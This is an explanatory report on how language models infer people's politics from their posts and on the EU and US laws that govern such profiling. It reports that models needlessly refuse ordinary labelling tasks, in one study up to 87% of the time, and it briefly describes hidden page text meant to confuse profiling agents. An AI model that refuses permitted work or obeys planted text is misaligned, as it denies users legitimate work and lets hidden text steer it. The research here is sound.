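*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) was the first study to measure refusals systematically. It asked nine models to infer eight traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The traits included age, income and place of residence, but not politics. GPT-4 was the most accurate, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Llama 2 refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7%.

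Even PaLM 2's refusal rate overstates its resistance to profiling. Many of its refusals came in response to comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for distressing content may have caused them. The low refusal rates did not surprise Staab and colleagues, because developers had mostly trained their models to avoid offensive or directly harmful output, which does not include guessing someone's age from a comment about their commute.

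Little had changed by 2025, when Alizadeh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models and one open-weight model to infer the politics of X users, and none refused. Comparable refusal figures for 2026 models are hard to find. OpenAI's rules forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which may discourage outsiders from collecting such figures.

Refusal rates can differ enormously between models. *VISTA* (2026) counted how often six models refused to answer questions about people in photographs. GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, refused less than 2% of the time for every ethnic group. Two open-weight models refused far more often. Depending on the ethnicity of the person shown, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 35% to 51% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision 49% to 65%. When Qwen2-VL refused, it mostly replied that people should not be judged by their appearance.

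These results show that developers can train an open-weight model to refuse questions about people, although they are not evidence about political posts. However, users can remove refusals from any model whose weights they have downloaded.

Separate programs called guardrails can also screen requests before they reach the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test by Luo and colleagues in which the best guardrails did not detect attempts to work out a location from a picture. Adding a warning about location to the model's standing instructions risked making it worse at other tasks.

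### Why profiling requests are hard to recognise

Labelling a text's politics is an ordinary task. Political scientists sort speeches, manifestos and tweets by ideology, pollsters estimate support for a party from posts, and newspapers check whether their comment sections lean left or right. A provider that blocked requests for such labels would also block all this work.

A profiler and a political scientist can send a model identical requests, each asking which party the writer of a text favours without saying who the writer is. The answer becomes part of a political profile when someone links it to an account in their own records, which the provider never sees. A request for instructions to make a chemical weapon is different, because the instructions are harmful in themselves.

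A provider could look for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. But when few customers are profilers, even an accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people, the same base-rate problem that profilers face. Suppose that 1,000 customers use a model to sort political texts and that 10 of them are building lists of people to punish. A detector that correctly classified 90% of each group would flag 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the other 990, so eleven out of twelve flagged customers would be innocent. The provider could ask flagged customers to explain what they are doing, but a profiler could lie and claim to be a pollster.

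Refusals also hinder legitimate users. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models needlessly refused to label texts while playing a person from a given social group. The models refused 14.7% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, 5.6% of requests to judge politeness and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. For offensiveness, the rate ranged from zero for some models to 87% for the worst.

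Collecting more data can make up for refusals only if they are random. In *VISTA*, Phi-3.5-Vision refused to answer 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people. A similar gap in a political study would distort the totals by underrepresenting some groups. For example, if a model refused to label angry posts about immigration, a poll based on its labels would undercount the people who write them.

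### Removing the knowledge before training

Since people can undo refusals, researchers have looked for safeguards that survive tampering, such as filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, and their other abilities did not suffer.

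This approach suits biological weapons because the crucial knowledge is technical and appears in relatively few documents. A filter can recognise most of these documents by their vocabulary, and a model trained without them can still write an email or explain a novel.

The knowledge behind political profiling is spread throughout ordinary writing. A model learns the link between school prayer and Republicans from news stories, local forums, comedy and arguments under videos. It learns weaker associations, such as the one between electric trucks and Democrats, from text that may not mention a party. Removing every source of these associations from the training data would mean discarding much of the ordinary writing about American life. The resulting model could not summarise an election story or explain why two senators disagree.

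Filtering has a second weakness here. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. In political profiling, the post contains most of the information the model needs. A model trained without any information about either party could still identify whether a writer supports or opposes abortion rights. The user would need only a paragraph to explain which party holds which view.

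Filtering would most reduce the accuracy of guesses based on trucks, music and food, because a paragraph could not replace the many weak associations between tastes and political parties. But someone would first have to list all these associations, and nobody knows how to find and remove them.

### What refusals can still do

Refusals are still useful for requests that name a private person. If someone asks a chatbot whether a colleague or their child's teacher is a Democrat, the purpose is fairly clear. Few pollsters or political scientists would ask such a question, so a model could refuse it without disrupting much legitimate work.

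Many people will give up after a refusal. Downloading and setting up another model takes time, and someone who is only curious or angry may lose interest first. Refusals therefore matter for harassment, because the people who sent in names after Charlie Kirk's killing were mostly members of the public acting within days. They matter less for a state agency with programmers and a budget. ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, for example, did not prevent the campaign.

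Refusals and written rules can also influence what people consider acceptable. A company will find it harder to advertise political labels for named individuals if its supplier forbids the practice. The supplier can also close the company's account for breaking the rule, without proving that anyone was hurt. Even an open-weight model's refusals have some effect, because many people run the model unaltered.

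This argument depends on models refusing, and on the evidence so far they rarely do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer or university, searches the web and assembles a profile. It took less than ten minutes and cost under $3 per person, and more than 90% of the facts it collected were correct. A request to investigate a named person should be among the easiest to recognise, yet refusals evidently did not stop the agent.

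### Rewriting posts to hide traits

People can also try to protect themselves by rewriting what they post. Because this changes the text itself, it should in principle work whether the profiler uses a hosted model, an open-weight model or a classifier from 2013. It also needs no cooperation from the provider or the profiler.

The simplest tools delete certain kinds of words. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft, which replaced every place, person, organisation, date, age and number it detected with an asterisk. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing where users lived fell from about 86% to 55%, so it still located more than half of them.

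The table shows why by comparing GPT-4's accuracy before and after the deletions for the five traits the tool was meant to hide: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The researchers had rated each trait from 1 to 5 by how hard it was for a person to infer.

| Difficulty for a human reader | Original comments | After deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
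| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Deletion worked best when the user had more or less stated the trait. It worked less well at levels 2 and 3, where a reader had to infer the trait from context. At level 4, people often had to look something up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool could delete that name. The small drop at level 5 means little, because at most 20 of the traits were that hard.

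Language models can anonymise text better than commercial tools because they detect the same clues that a profiler's model would. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model guess a writer's traits and list the clues it had used, then had a model rewrite the text to remove those clues, and repeated the cycle. A comment that mentions a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, might become a comment about an annoying junction. The method left less for a profiler to infer than commercial tools did and preserved more of the text's meaning. In a test with 50 people, readers preferred its rewrites.

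Neither study covered politics, where hiding the trait often means losing the message. "I loaded the pickup after church" can become "I loaded the car this morning" with little loss of meaning. But if someone writes that the school board was right to allow prayer before football games, a rewrite that concealed the writer's side would leave only the fact that the board had made a decision. Rewriting therefore protects people best when their posts reveal their politics only through small details, and models already struggle to infer a party from such posts.

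Missing one clue can also make rewriting the others ineffective, because a few texts can determine the label. If three of someone's posts reveal their party and a rewriting tool has an 80% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one revealing post remains is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Most people would need such a tool because they are bad at spotting the clues themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge which traits a model could infer from short texts. Participants did only a little better than chance, and they usually failed when they tried to rewrite the texts to block the inference. A person who grew up in Melbourne, for example, may not realise that other cities have no hook turns, and so may not see that mentioning one is a clue.

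Users of a hosted rewriting tool have to send the provider the text they want to protect. An open-weight model avoids this problem because it can rewrite posts on the user's own computer.

Rewriting posts doesn't change copies that someone has already saved. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools still showed profiles, including phone numbers, assembled from posts that people had deleted. Friends, employers and universities also publish information that the person it describes can't rewrite. The researchers suggest that these publishers remove hidden data from files and make it harder to link different pages about the same person. They also tested hidden text that people could add to their own pages to confuse an agent. This text can work only if the agent obeys it, and a developer who knows about it can train the next model to ignore it.

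Platforms could do more than individuals by limiting bulk access to posts. On X, that access already costs a profiler far more than running a model. But platforms also use the data themselves. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large platforms with built-in AI features, and half said explicitly that they used users' published content as material for their models' answers. The researchers reported the leaks they had found to the platforms concerned. Some never replied, and only one said it intended to address the problem.

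## European law on inferred political opinions

A company in the European Union that uses people's public posts to infer which party they support will usually break the law. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It governs what organisations do with information about people, whatever software they use, so using an open-weight model gives a company no legal advantage. It may give a practical one, because regulators have to find out about the profiling before they can act.

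### A firm labels a million accounts

Suppose a market-research firm in Munich saves 100 public posts from each of a million accounts, uses Llama to assign every account to a German party, and sells the list to campaigns.

The GDPR applies if the posts relate to people whom someone could reasonably identify. Most do, including many written under pseudonyms, because posts often contain enough information to identify the writer. Labelling the accounts is profiling, which Article 4 defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person. The article's examples include interests, behaviour and location but not politics, though the list is open-ended.

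Profiling is legal under certain conditions. The firm needs a legal basis from Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people it profiles. It must tell the writers what it is doing, normally within a month, because it took their posts from a platform and not from them. It has to assess the risks beforehand, keep records and let people object. Contacting a million people would be expensive, and many of them would object. The law waives individual notices that would take disproportionate effort, but the firm would still have to publish the same information.

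Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Such data includes anything revealing a person's political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. A firm that qualifies for an exception still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

### Opinions that people never stated

The firm's data may fall under Article 9 even if it collected only posts about trucks and football, because political opinions can be inferred from them. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a similar question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that Article 9 covered the partner's name because readers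 could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact, including political views.

A party label inferred from posts about trucks is therefore political data, just like a party's membership record. The status of the posts is less clear. According to a 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, it is hard to say which data "reveal" something sensitive when AI can make almost anything relevant. Models can sometimes infer a party from a comment about cars, so on a literal reading, everyone who stores such comments is processing political data and needs an exception. That would make ordinary online business nearly impossible, and the Court has not gone that far. But this uncertainty does not help the Munich firm,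 because it produces the political labels itself.

### Whether a wrong label counts

If the model is right about 80% of accounts, it mislabels 200,000 of the million people. The firm could argue that Article 9 does not cover these false labels, because it protects data "revealing" an opinion and a false label does not reveal one.

Austria's courts have considered inferred political opinions in a case about the national postal company, Österreichische Post. From 2017 the company used an algorithm to estimate which parties Austrians were likely to favour, based on statistical data about groups. It held the names, addresses and birth dates of millions of people and meant to sell the results for election advertising, according to the privacy organisation noyb's *Legal Analysis*. One man whom it had labelled a likely supporter of a right-wing populist party sued. He found the label "insulting"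 and "shameful", according to Baker Tilly's *ECJ rules on GDPR claims for damages*. According to the law firm CMS, the Austrian Supreme Court decided that the estimate was special category data because it imputed a political opinion to him. Processing it without his explicit consent was illegal.

The Court of Justice has since settled the point for the whole EU. In July 2023, it held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn anything sensitive. In October 2024, in a case about medicines sold through Amazon (C-21/23), it added that a probable inference is enough, so a customer's order counts as health data even though the medicine may be for someone else.

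Protecting people from wrong labels also makes practical sense. If the ban covered only correct labels, nobody could tell which 800,000 records were illegal, because the firm doesn't know which of its labels are wrong. A firm would also improve its legal position by using a less accurate model. An employer who rejects an applicant labelled as a supporter of a radical party does the same harm if the label is wrong.

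The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but to correct a wrong party label they would have to reveal the party they really support. They are usually better off asking the firm to delete the label.

### Consent, membership and public posts

Four of the exceptions in Article 9 matter most for political profiling.

| Exception | What it permits | Use to the Munich firm |
|---|---|---|
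| Explicit consent | Processing for a purpose the person has clearly agreed to | None, since it asked nobody |
| Political organisations | Internal records on members, former members and regular contacts | None, since it is a business profiling strangers |
| Data "manifestly made public" | Using sensitive facts that people have deliberately published | Covers openly stated affiliations |
| Substantial public interest | Processing that EU or national law allows, with safeguards | None without such a law |

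The Court of Justice reads the exception for public data narrowly, although this exception looks the most promising because every post on the firm's list is public. In *Bundeskartellamt*, Meta had collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that people do not make their interests public by visiting a site. Clicking a "Like" button there makes that information public only if they have knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people.

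A second case, C-446/21, concerned Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the Court ruled that, even if this remark had made his orientation public, it did not entitle Meta to collect other data about his orientation from outside websites and apps to target advertising at him.

Someone whose public profile reads "Green voter" has therefore published a political opinion, and the firm may be able to record it. Posting about cycling does not count as publishing one. A user who argues every week for a speed limit on German motorways is a harder case, because that user has published an opinion about speed limits but has never named a party. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a model that infers party from posts like these. The firm could argue that, unlike Meta, it used only what people had posted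 openly. It would probably lose, because the exception covers facts that people have published themselves, and none of these users published the party that the model inferred.

This would make the list much less valuable. Openly partisan words appeared in fewer than 2% of the American Twitter bios that Essig and DellaPosta studied. At that rate, the firm could keep labels for fewer than 20,000 of its million accounts, which it could have found with a keyword search.

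### Spain's attempt to let parties collect opinions

The GDPR's preamble suggests that national law can make an exception for political parties, letting them compile data on people's political opinions during elections if the country's democratic system requires it and people have adequate safeguards. In December 2018, Spain changed its electoral law to allow parties to collect such data during election campaigns. Critics feared that parties would use the new law to profile voters based on their social-media posts.

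In March 2019, Spain's data protection authority issued rules under which parties could use only opinions that people had freely expressed, and could not use AI to infer anyone's ideology from other data. Despite these rules, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the provision allowing parties to collect political opinions two months later. Parliament had not said which public interest justified the collection or set limits on it, and the judges held that the law itself had to contain the safeguards.

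A neighbouring paragraph, which remains in force, lets Spanish parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during election campaigns, but Article 9 of the GDPR still restricts what they can do with political opinions they find there.

### A Belgian fine for sorting Twitter users

The closest real case to the Munich example began in July 2018, when a scandal over Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron, dominated French Twitter. EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian organisation that studies disinformation, examined whether a few hyperactive accounts were inflating the story. It used data on 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities, according to *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a ruling by Belgium's Autorité de protection des données. EU DisinfoLab acknowledged that one group, supporters of the left-wing party La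 France insoumise, contained some false positives.

When critics challenged the work, the organisation and its volunteer researcher, Nicolas Vanderbiest, each posted spreadsheets of the underlying data. Some contained full names and profile texts that mentioned religion or sexual orientation. The French regulator received about 240 complaints and requests for information.

EU DisinfoLab argued in its defence that the data was public and that users had chosen their own pseudonyms. The Belgian authority answered that public data is still legally protected, and that some of these "pseudonyms" consisted of a first name and surname. People who tweeted about a scandal also could not have expected anyone to classify them by party or as "Russophile", especially if they had never declared an affiliation.

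EU countries may relax data protection rules for journalism. The authority accepted that the study contributed to a public debate, so EU DisinfoLab did not have to notify every user beforehand. But the organisation could not rely on the separate exception for scientific research, because it had no public privacy policy and no record of how it handled the data. It had also skipped the required risk assessment. The authority found that posting the raw data violated Article 9 and the rules on security and transparency.

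The Dutch-language magazine Computable reports fines of €2,700 for the organisation and €1,200 for the researcher, which together come to less than €1.20 for each account they classified. The GDPR permits fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority made allowances for the organisation because the GDPR was only a few months old at the time and Belgium had not yet written its own rules on journalism.

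A firm that sells political labels privately could hardly claim to be informing the public. University researchers who repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment in Europe would have a better case, provided they removed identifying details where possible and documented their safeguards.

### Reprimands for political advertisers

Regulators have also acted against campaigns that used a platform's guesses about people's politics. Before Germany's 2021 election, the television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* asked viewers to install a browser extension that logged the political ads they saw on Facebook and how the parties had targeted those ads. The logs showed that every party in the German parliament targeted ads this way. In March 2023 noyb, where Schrems is now honorary chairman, used the data to file complaints against six parties.

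On 24 September 2026 the Berlin data protection commissioner decided four of these cases, against the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left. *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* (Rochel, 2026) cites her office's spokesperson as saying that the parties had targeted people by their presumed political opinions without explicit consent. The parties and Facebook's owner, Meta, had also failed to explain properly how they used the data. The commissioner reprimanded the parties but did not fine them or ban the practice.

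EU law does not excuse the parties just because Facebook did the sorting and they probably never saw an individual profile. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that an organisation running a Facebook page shares responsibility with Facebook when it chooses which kinds of people to reach or measure, even if it receives only anonymous statistics.

The reach of the Berlin decisions is unclear. Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, notes that noyb published only the first page of each letter, which leaves out the commissioner's reasoning. The decisions are also not final. The case against the far-right AfD is still open because the party refused to hand over information. A Berlin court ordered it to do so in March 2026, and the party appealed.

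The decisions came three and a half years after the complaints, with another federal election in between. By then some parties had changed their methods. Just before the 2025 election, noyb found them using "proxy targeting", such as showing ads to people interested in bands popular on the right. If a party picks a band because its fans are right-wing, the Lithuanian ruling suggests that the party is still processing political opinions, but a regulator would have to prove why the party chose that band.

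The European Commission has broken similar rules. In September 2023 one of its departments ran ads on X for a proposed law, which critics call "chat control", that would let authorities order scans of private messages for child abuse material. The department mainly wanted to win over people in the Netherlands, and it excluded users who sympathised with the AfD or criticised the EU, according to heise online's *Advertising for chat control*. The Commission argued that the EU treaties authorise it to inform the public. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, replied that this did not permit microtargeting without explicit consent, and reprimanded the Commission in December 2024.

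### Compensation for the people labelled

People can also go to court themselves. The Austrian who sued over his party label asked for €1,000, although Österreichische Post had not passed the label on to anyone. The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice whether annoyance was enough for compensation. The Court ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, according to a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023). Claimants must show that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it, but the damage does not have to be serious. National courts decide the amount.

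Few people will sue alone for a few hundred euros, even if they learn of the label. But a company could still worry about facing many claims at once. If 10,000 of the million people on the Munich firm's list each won €200, the firm would owe €2 million.

### The new rules on political advertising

The Berlin commissioner judged the 2021 ads under the law of the time. Since 10 October 2025 a stricter law, Regulation 2024/900, has governed political advertising in the EU. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if it meets three conditions:

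- The organisation using the data collected it from the person directly.
- The person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling based on special category data.

A list of party labels inferred from posts would fail all three conditions. The last is stricter than the GDPR, because even a voter who wants ads matched to their politics cannot consent to this kind of profiling. The regulation also requires political ads to carry labels showing who paid for them and whether the sponsor targeted them. Breaches can cost up to 6% of a sponsor's or company's annual turnover.

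Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU, so German parties can no longer advertise through them as they did in 2021. But the targeting rules cover only online advertising, so a party that used inferred labels to decide which doors to knock on would be subject only to the GDPR.

### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of systems that infer individuals' political opinions from biometric data, which means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or gait. The ban would cover a program that guessed people's party from their profile pictures, as researchers did in the 2021 study of facial recognition. It does not cover inferring political opinions from people's posts, which language models have made easier, because what someone writes about is not biometric data.

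Two other parts of the Act come close to covering political profiling. One bans scoring people on their social behaviour if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. This might apply to a city that denied housing to people because their posts suggested political views it disliked, though nobody appears to have tested it. The other classifies AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk and requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight. But it exempts campaign-organising tools whose output voters do not see, and this exemption probably covers a tool that produces a private list of party labels.

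The European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments simplify compliance, keep the law's main provisions and ban "nudifier" apps.

### The Digital Omnibus

In autumn 2025, a draft leaked of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU data law. It would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact. Information deduced through profiling would no longer have been covered automatically, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Package* by the law firm Gibson Dunn. In an example from Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, Article 9 would still have protected the statement "I support the EPP", a European party, but not an opinion inferred from someone's browsing history.

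Under that draft, the Munich firm could have argued that its labels were ordinary personal data and that it had a legitimate interest in selling them. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal in November 2025. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

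The published proposal still narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. A firm that labelled only pseudonymous accounts might then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it, and passed the list to a customer better able to find the names. The member governments rejected this change in the position they adopted on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition but added standards for pseudonymising data.

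Another proposed change would make it easier to develop AI models from data that happens to include sensitive facts. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Commission's version would cover only organisations that do not aim to process such facts. Someone building a general language model might benefit, but a company training a party classifier would not, because it aims to process political opinions.

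None of this is law yet. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and then has to negotiate with the governments. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*, so the final text could still differ a good deal from the governments' version.

### Individuals, security services and companies abroad

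The GDPR does not apply to individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who uses a downloaded model to guess their colleagues' politics, and tells nobody, is probably exempt. Publishing the results online would end the exemption, as the Court of Justice decided in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about other volunteers on a public web page. A European who posted a list like those made after Charlie Kirk's killing would therefore have to follow the GDPR. They might claim the exception for journalism, which the Court has extended to people who are not professional journalists, but a regulator would weigh the public interest against the harm to the people named.

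National security is outside the GDPR, because the EU treaties leave it to each country. An intelligence service that labels citizens by party has to follow only its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Police come under a separate EU directive, which lets them process political opinions only when strictly necessary, with safeguards, and in certain cases, such as when a law authorises it or people have made the opinions public.

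The Convention offers some protection against both. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had violated the privacy of John Catt, a 94-year-old peace campaigner with no record of violence, by keeping notes on the protests he attended. Catt knew about the notes only because he had asked the police for his records, a kind of request that intelligence services can usually refuse.

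Companies outside Europe must follow the GDPR if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but regulators struggle to collect fines from them. France fined Clearview AI, the American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 for building its search engine from people's online photographs. It added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown it had complied. The Netherlands fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that European law does not apply to it. A vendor like GoLaxy, with the Chinese state as a customer, has even less reason to cooperate.

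### Labelling that nobody sees

Open-weight models also make illegal profiling inside the EU easier to hide. Regulators learned about the cases above because outsiders could see some of the evidence. EU DisinfoLab posted its own spreadsheets, television viewers recorded the parties' ads, and a Dutch researcher found the Commission's targeting choices in X's public ad archive. If the Munich firm labels accounts on its own machines and sells the list discreetly, the people on it will not notice.

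Anyone in the EU can ask a company what data it holds about them, including its inferences, and the company normally has a month to answer. But they have to know which company to ask. Regulators can demand documents and inspect a firm's computers once they suspect wrongdoing, which they are most likely to learn of through a leak, a former employee or a customer's complaint. Even a well-known party can delay an investigation for years, as the AfD did with its appeal.

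### What the developer of a model owes

A developer that only releases a model has few duties to the people others profile with it. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for it. Meta is therefore responsible for any personal data it used to train Llama, but not for someone else's use of Llama to sort accounts by party. The GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to consider privacy when designing their products. A company that labelled accounts for customers would have more duties, because it would process the data itself.

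Most of the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and developers of open-source models are exempt from some of them. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must look for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its parameters times its training tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold.

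The EU's new directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an invasion of privacy alone.

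## Law in the United States and elsewhere

If the Munich firm moved to Richmond, Virginia, and labelled a million American accounts, it could sell the list to campaigns without asking for anyone's consent. Its main duties would be to publish a privacy notice and to stop selling the labels of people who object.

### Why American law permits most profiling

Congress had passed no general consumer privacy law as of January 2026, according to Foley's *U.S. State Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law Comparison* (2026). Federal law protects particular records, such as medical files, and regulates particular uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, covers companies that supply reports on people's character or reputation for hiring, lending or insurance. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed personal profiles to recruiters without following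 that law. The Richmond firm avoids the Act's requirements by selling only to campaigns.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics, a location-data company, of selling inferences about people's political activities, religion and health. The company had drawn these inferences from phone location data without making sure that people had consented. That data was not public, so the case is a weak precedent against a firm that reads public posts.

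Nearly half the states had general privacy laws by 2026, according to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). They also apply to companies based elsewhere that do business in the state or collect data about its residents, though most aim to exempt small businesses. Virginia's law applies to a company with data on 100,000 Virginians, or on 25,000 if more than half its revenue comes from selling personal data. About 2.6% of Americans live in Virginia, so a million American accounts would include about 26,000 Virginians, just enough to meet the lower threshold.

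The Code of Virginia excludes "publicly available information" from personal data, so the firm can collect public posts freely. The party labels are probably personal data, since none of these users published them, but Virginia does not class them as "sensitive", so the firm can sell each label until the person opts out. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the firm would have 30 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty of up to $7,500 for each one (Orrick, 2022).

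Virginia's law exempts nonprofit organisations, and a 2022 amendment added political organisations to that group. A campaign that built the list itself would therefore have no duties under this law to the people on it. Colorado's privacy law does cover nonprofits.

### Religion is sensitive, but politics is not

State laws give extra protection to certain kinds of data, but no state's general privacy law appears to include political opinions. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 5328* (2026), as introduced, defines sensitive data to include "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin; religious beliefs". The definition also covers health, finances, sexuality, immigration status, transgender status, genetic and biometric data, children's data and precise location.

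California's definition comes closer because it includes "religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership", which resembles the European list but omits political opinions. Socialism or libertarianism is arguably a philosophical belief, but a label such as "Democrat" fits that phrase less easily.

Some states regulate inferences. Colorado's rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about a person's religion, race, health, sexuality or citizenship that a company draws from personal data. Companies generally need consent to make them. California counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose them to a person who asks, even if it drew them from public records. A Californian could therefore ask a large profiling company which party label it has given them.

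A model may infer both religion and party from the same post. If someone writes about driving a truck to church, a company in Colorado may need that person's consent to label them "evangelical" but not to label them "Republican".

### Free speech as a defence

Companies can also defend profiling as free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed if the buyer wanted them for marketing. The Court reasoned that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech". The law also discriminated against marketers, because it let researchers and others use the same records.

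The ruling leaves room for a privacy law that applies more evenly. But a law against party labels would have the same weakness as Vermont's if it applied only to campaigns, and it would also restrict political speech, which American courts protect most strongly.

Courts have not always accepted a free-speech defence. In 2021 a judge in Chicago rejected Clearview AI's argument that it had a free-speech right to analyse public photographs. The judge allowed a lawsuit against Clearview to continue under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before measuring someone's face. In a settlement the following year, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States.

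The case shows that a state can sometimes regulate what a company extracts from public material, but it may not help much in regulating political labels. A measurement of a face identifies a person, as a fingerprint does, while a statement that someone is probably a Republican is an opinion of the kind journalists publish every day.

A pending case may clarify how far states can restrict data brokers. New Jersey lets judges and some other officials demand that companies remove their home addresses, and brokers say this violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to pause dozens of lawsuits against the brokers while an appeals court considers the question, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*. The law firm ZwillGen warns that New Jersey's newer law on data brokers could also face a constitutional challenge.

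### New Jersey's law on data brokers

New Jersey's legislature introduced and passed that newer law between 28 and 30 June 2026, and Governor Mikie Sherrill signed it on 30 June. The law was meant partly to raise money for the state budget. The New Jersey Office of Legislative Services' *Legislative Fiscal Estimate* (2026) suggests that the registration fees alone could bring in "millions or tens of millions of dollars annually".

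New Jersey's law covers data brokers, companies that knowingly collect or buy data about people they have no direct relationship with and then sell or license it. Brandmeyer explains in *Data Brokers & Beyond* that, unlike other states' broker laws, it also covers "data collectors", businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers. Both groups must register every year, describe their practices and pay a fee based on how many New Jersey residents they have data about. *N.J. campaigns brace for voter data shutdown under new law* (Wildstein, 2026) compares the cost with the cost in two other states.

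| State | Annual fee | Penalty for failing to register |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | $5,000 to $1.5 million | $2,500 a day, with no limit |
| California | About $6,000 | $200 a day, with no limit |
| Texas | $300 | At most $10,000 a year |

The law also bans the sale of sensitive data, even with the person's consent. A broker or collector that breaks this rule can owe $50,000 per record. Maryland has a similar ban, while Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of only some kinds of sensitive data, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation.

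Political data companies have two complaints, the first of which is about the fee. New Jersey has about 6.7 million registered voters, so a company with the whole voter file would pay $1.5 million a year, or about 22 cents a voter. In Greenwood's *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* (2026), Data Trust, the main supplier of voter data to Republican campaigns, said it might have to drop the state. L2's president, Paul Westcott, said losing New Jersey would leave the company without a true national sample. But he also said L2 could afford the fee and that the objection was "more about the principle".

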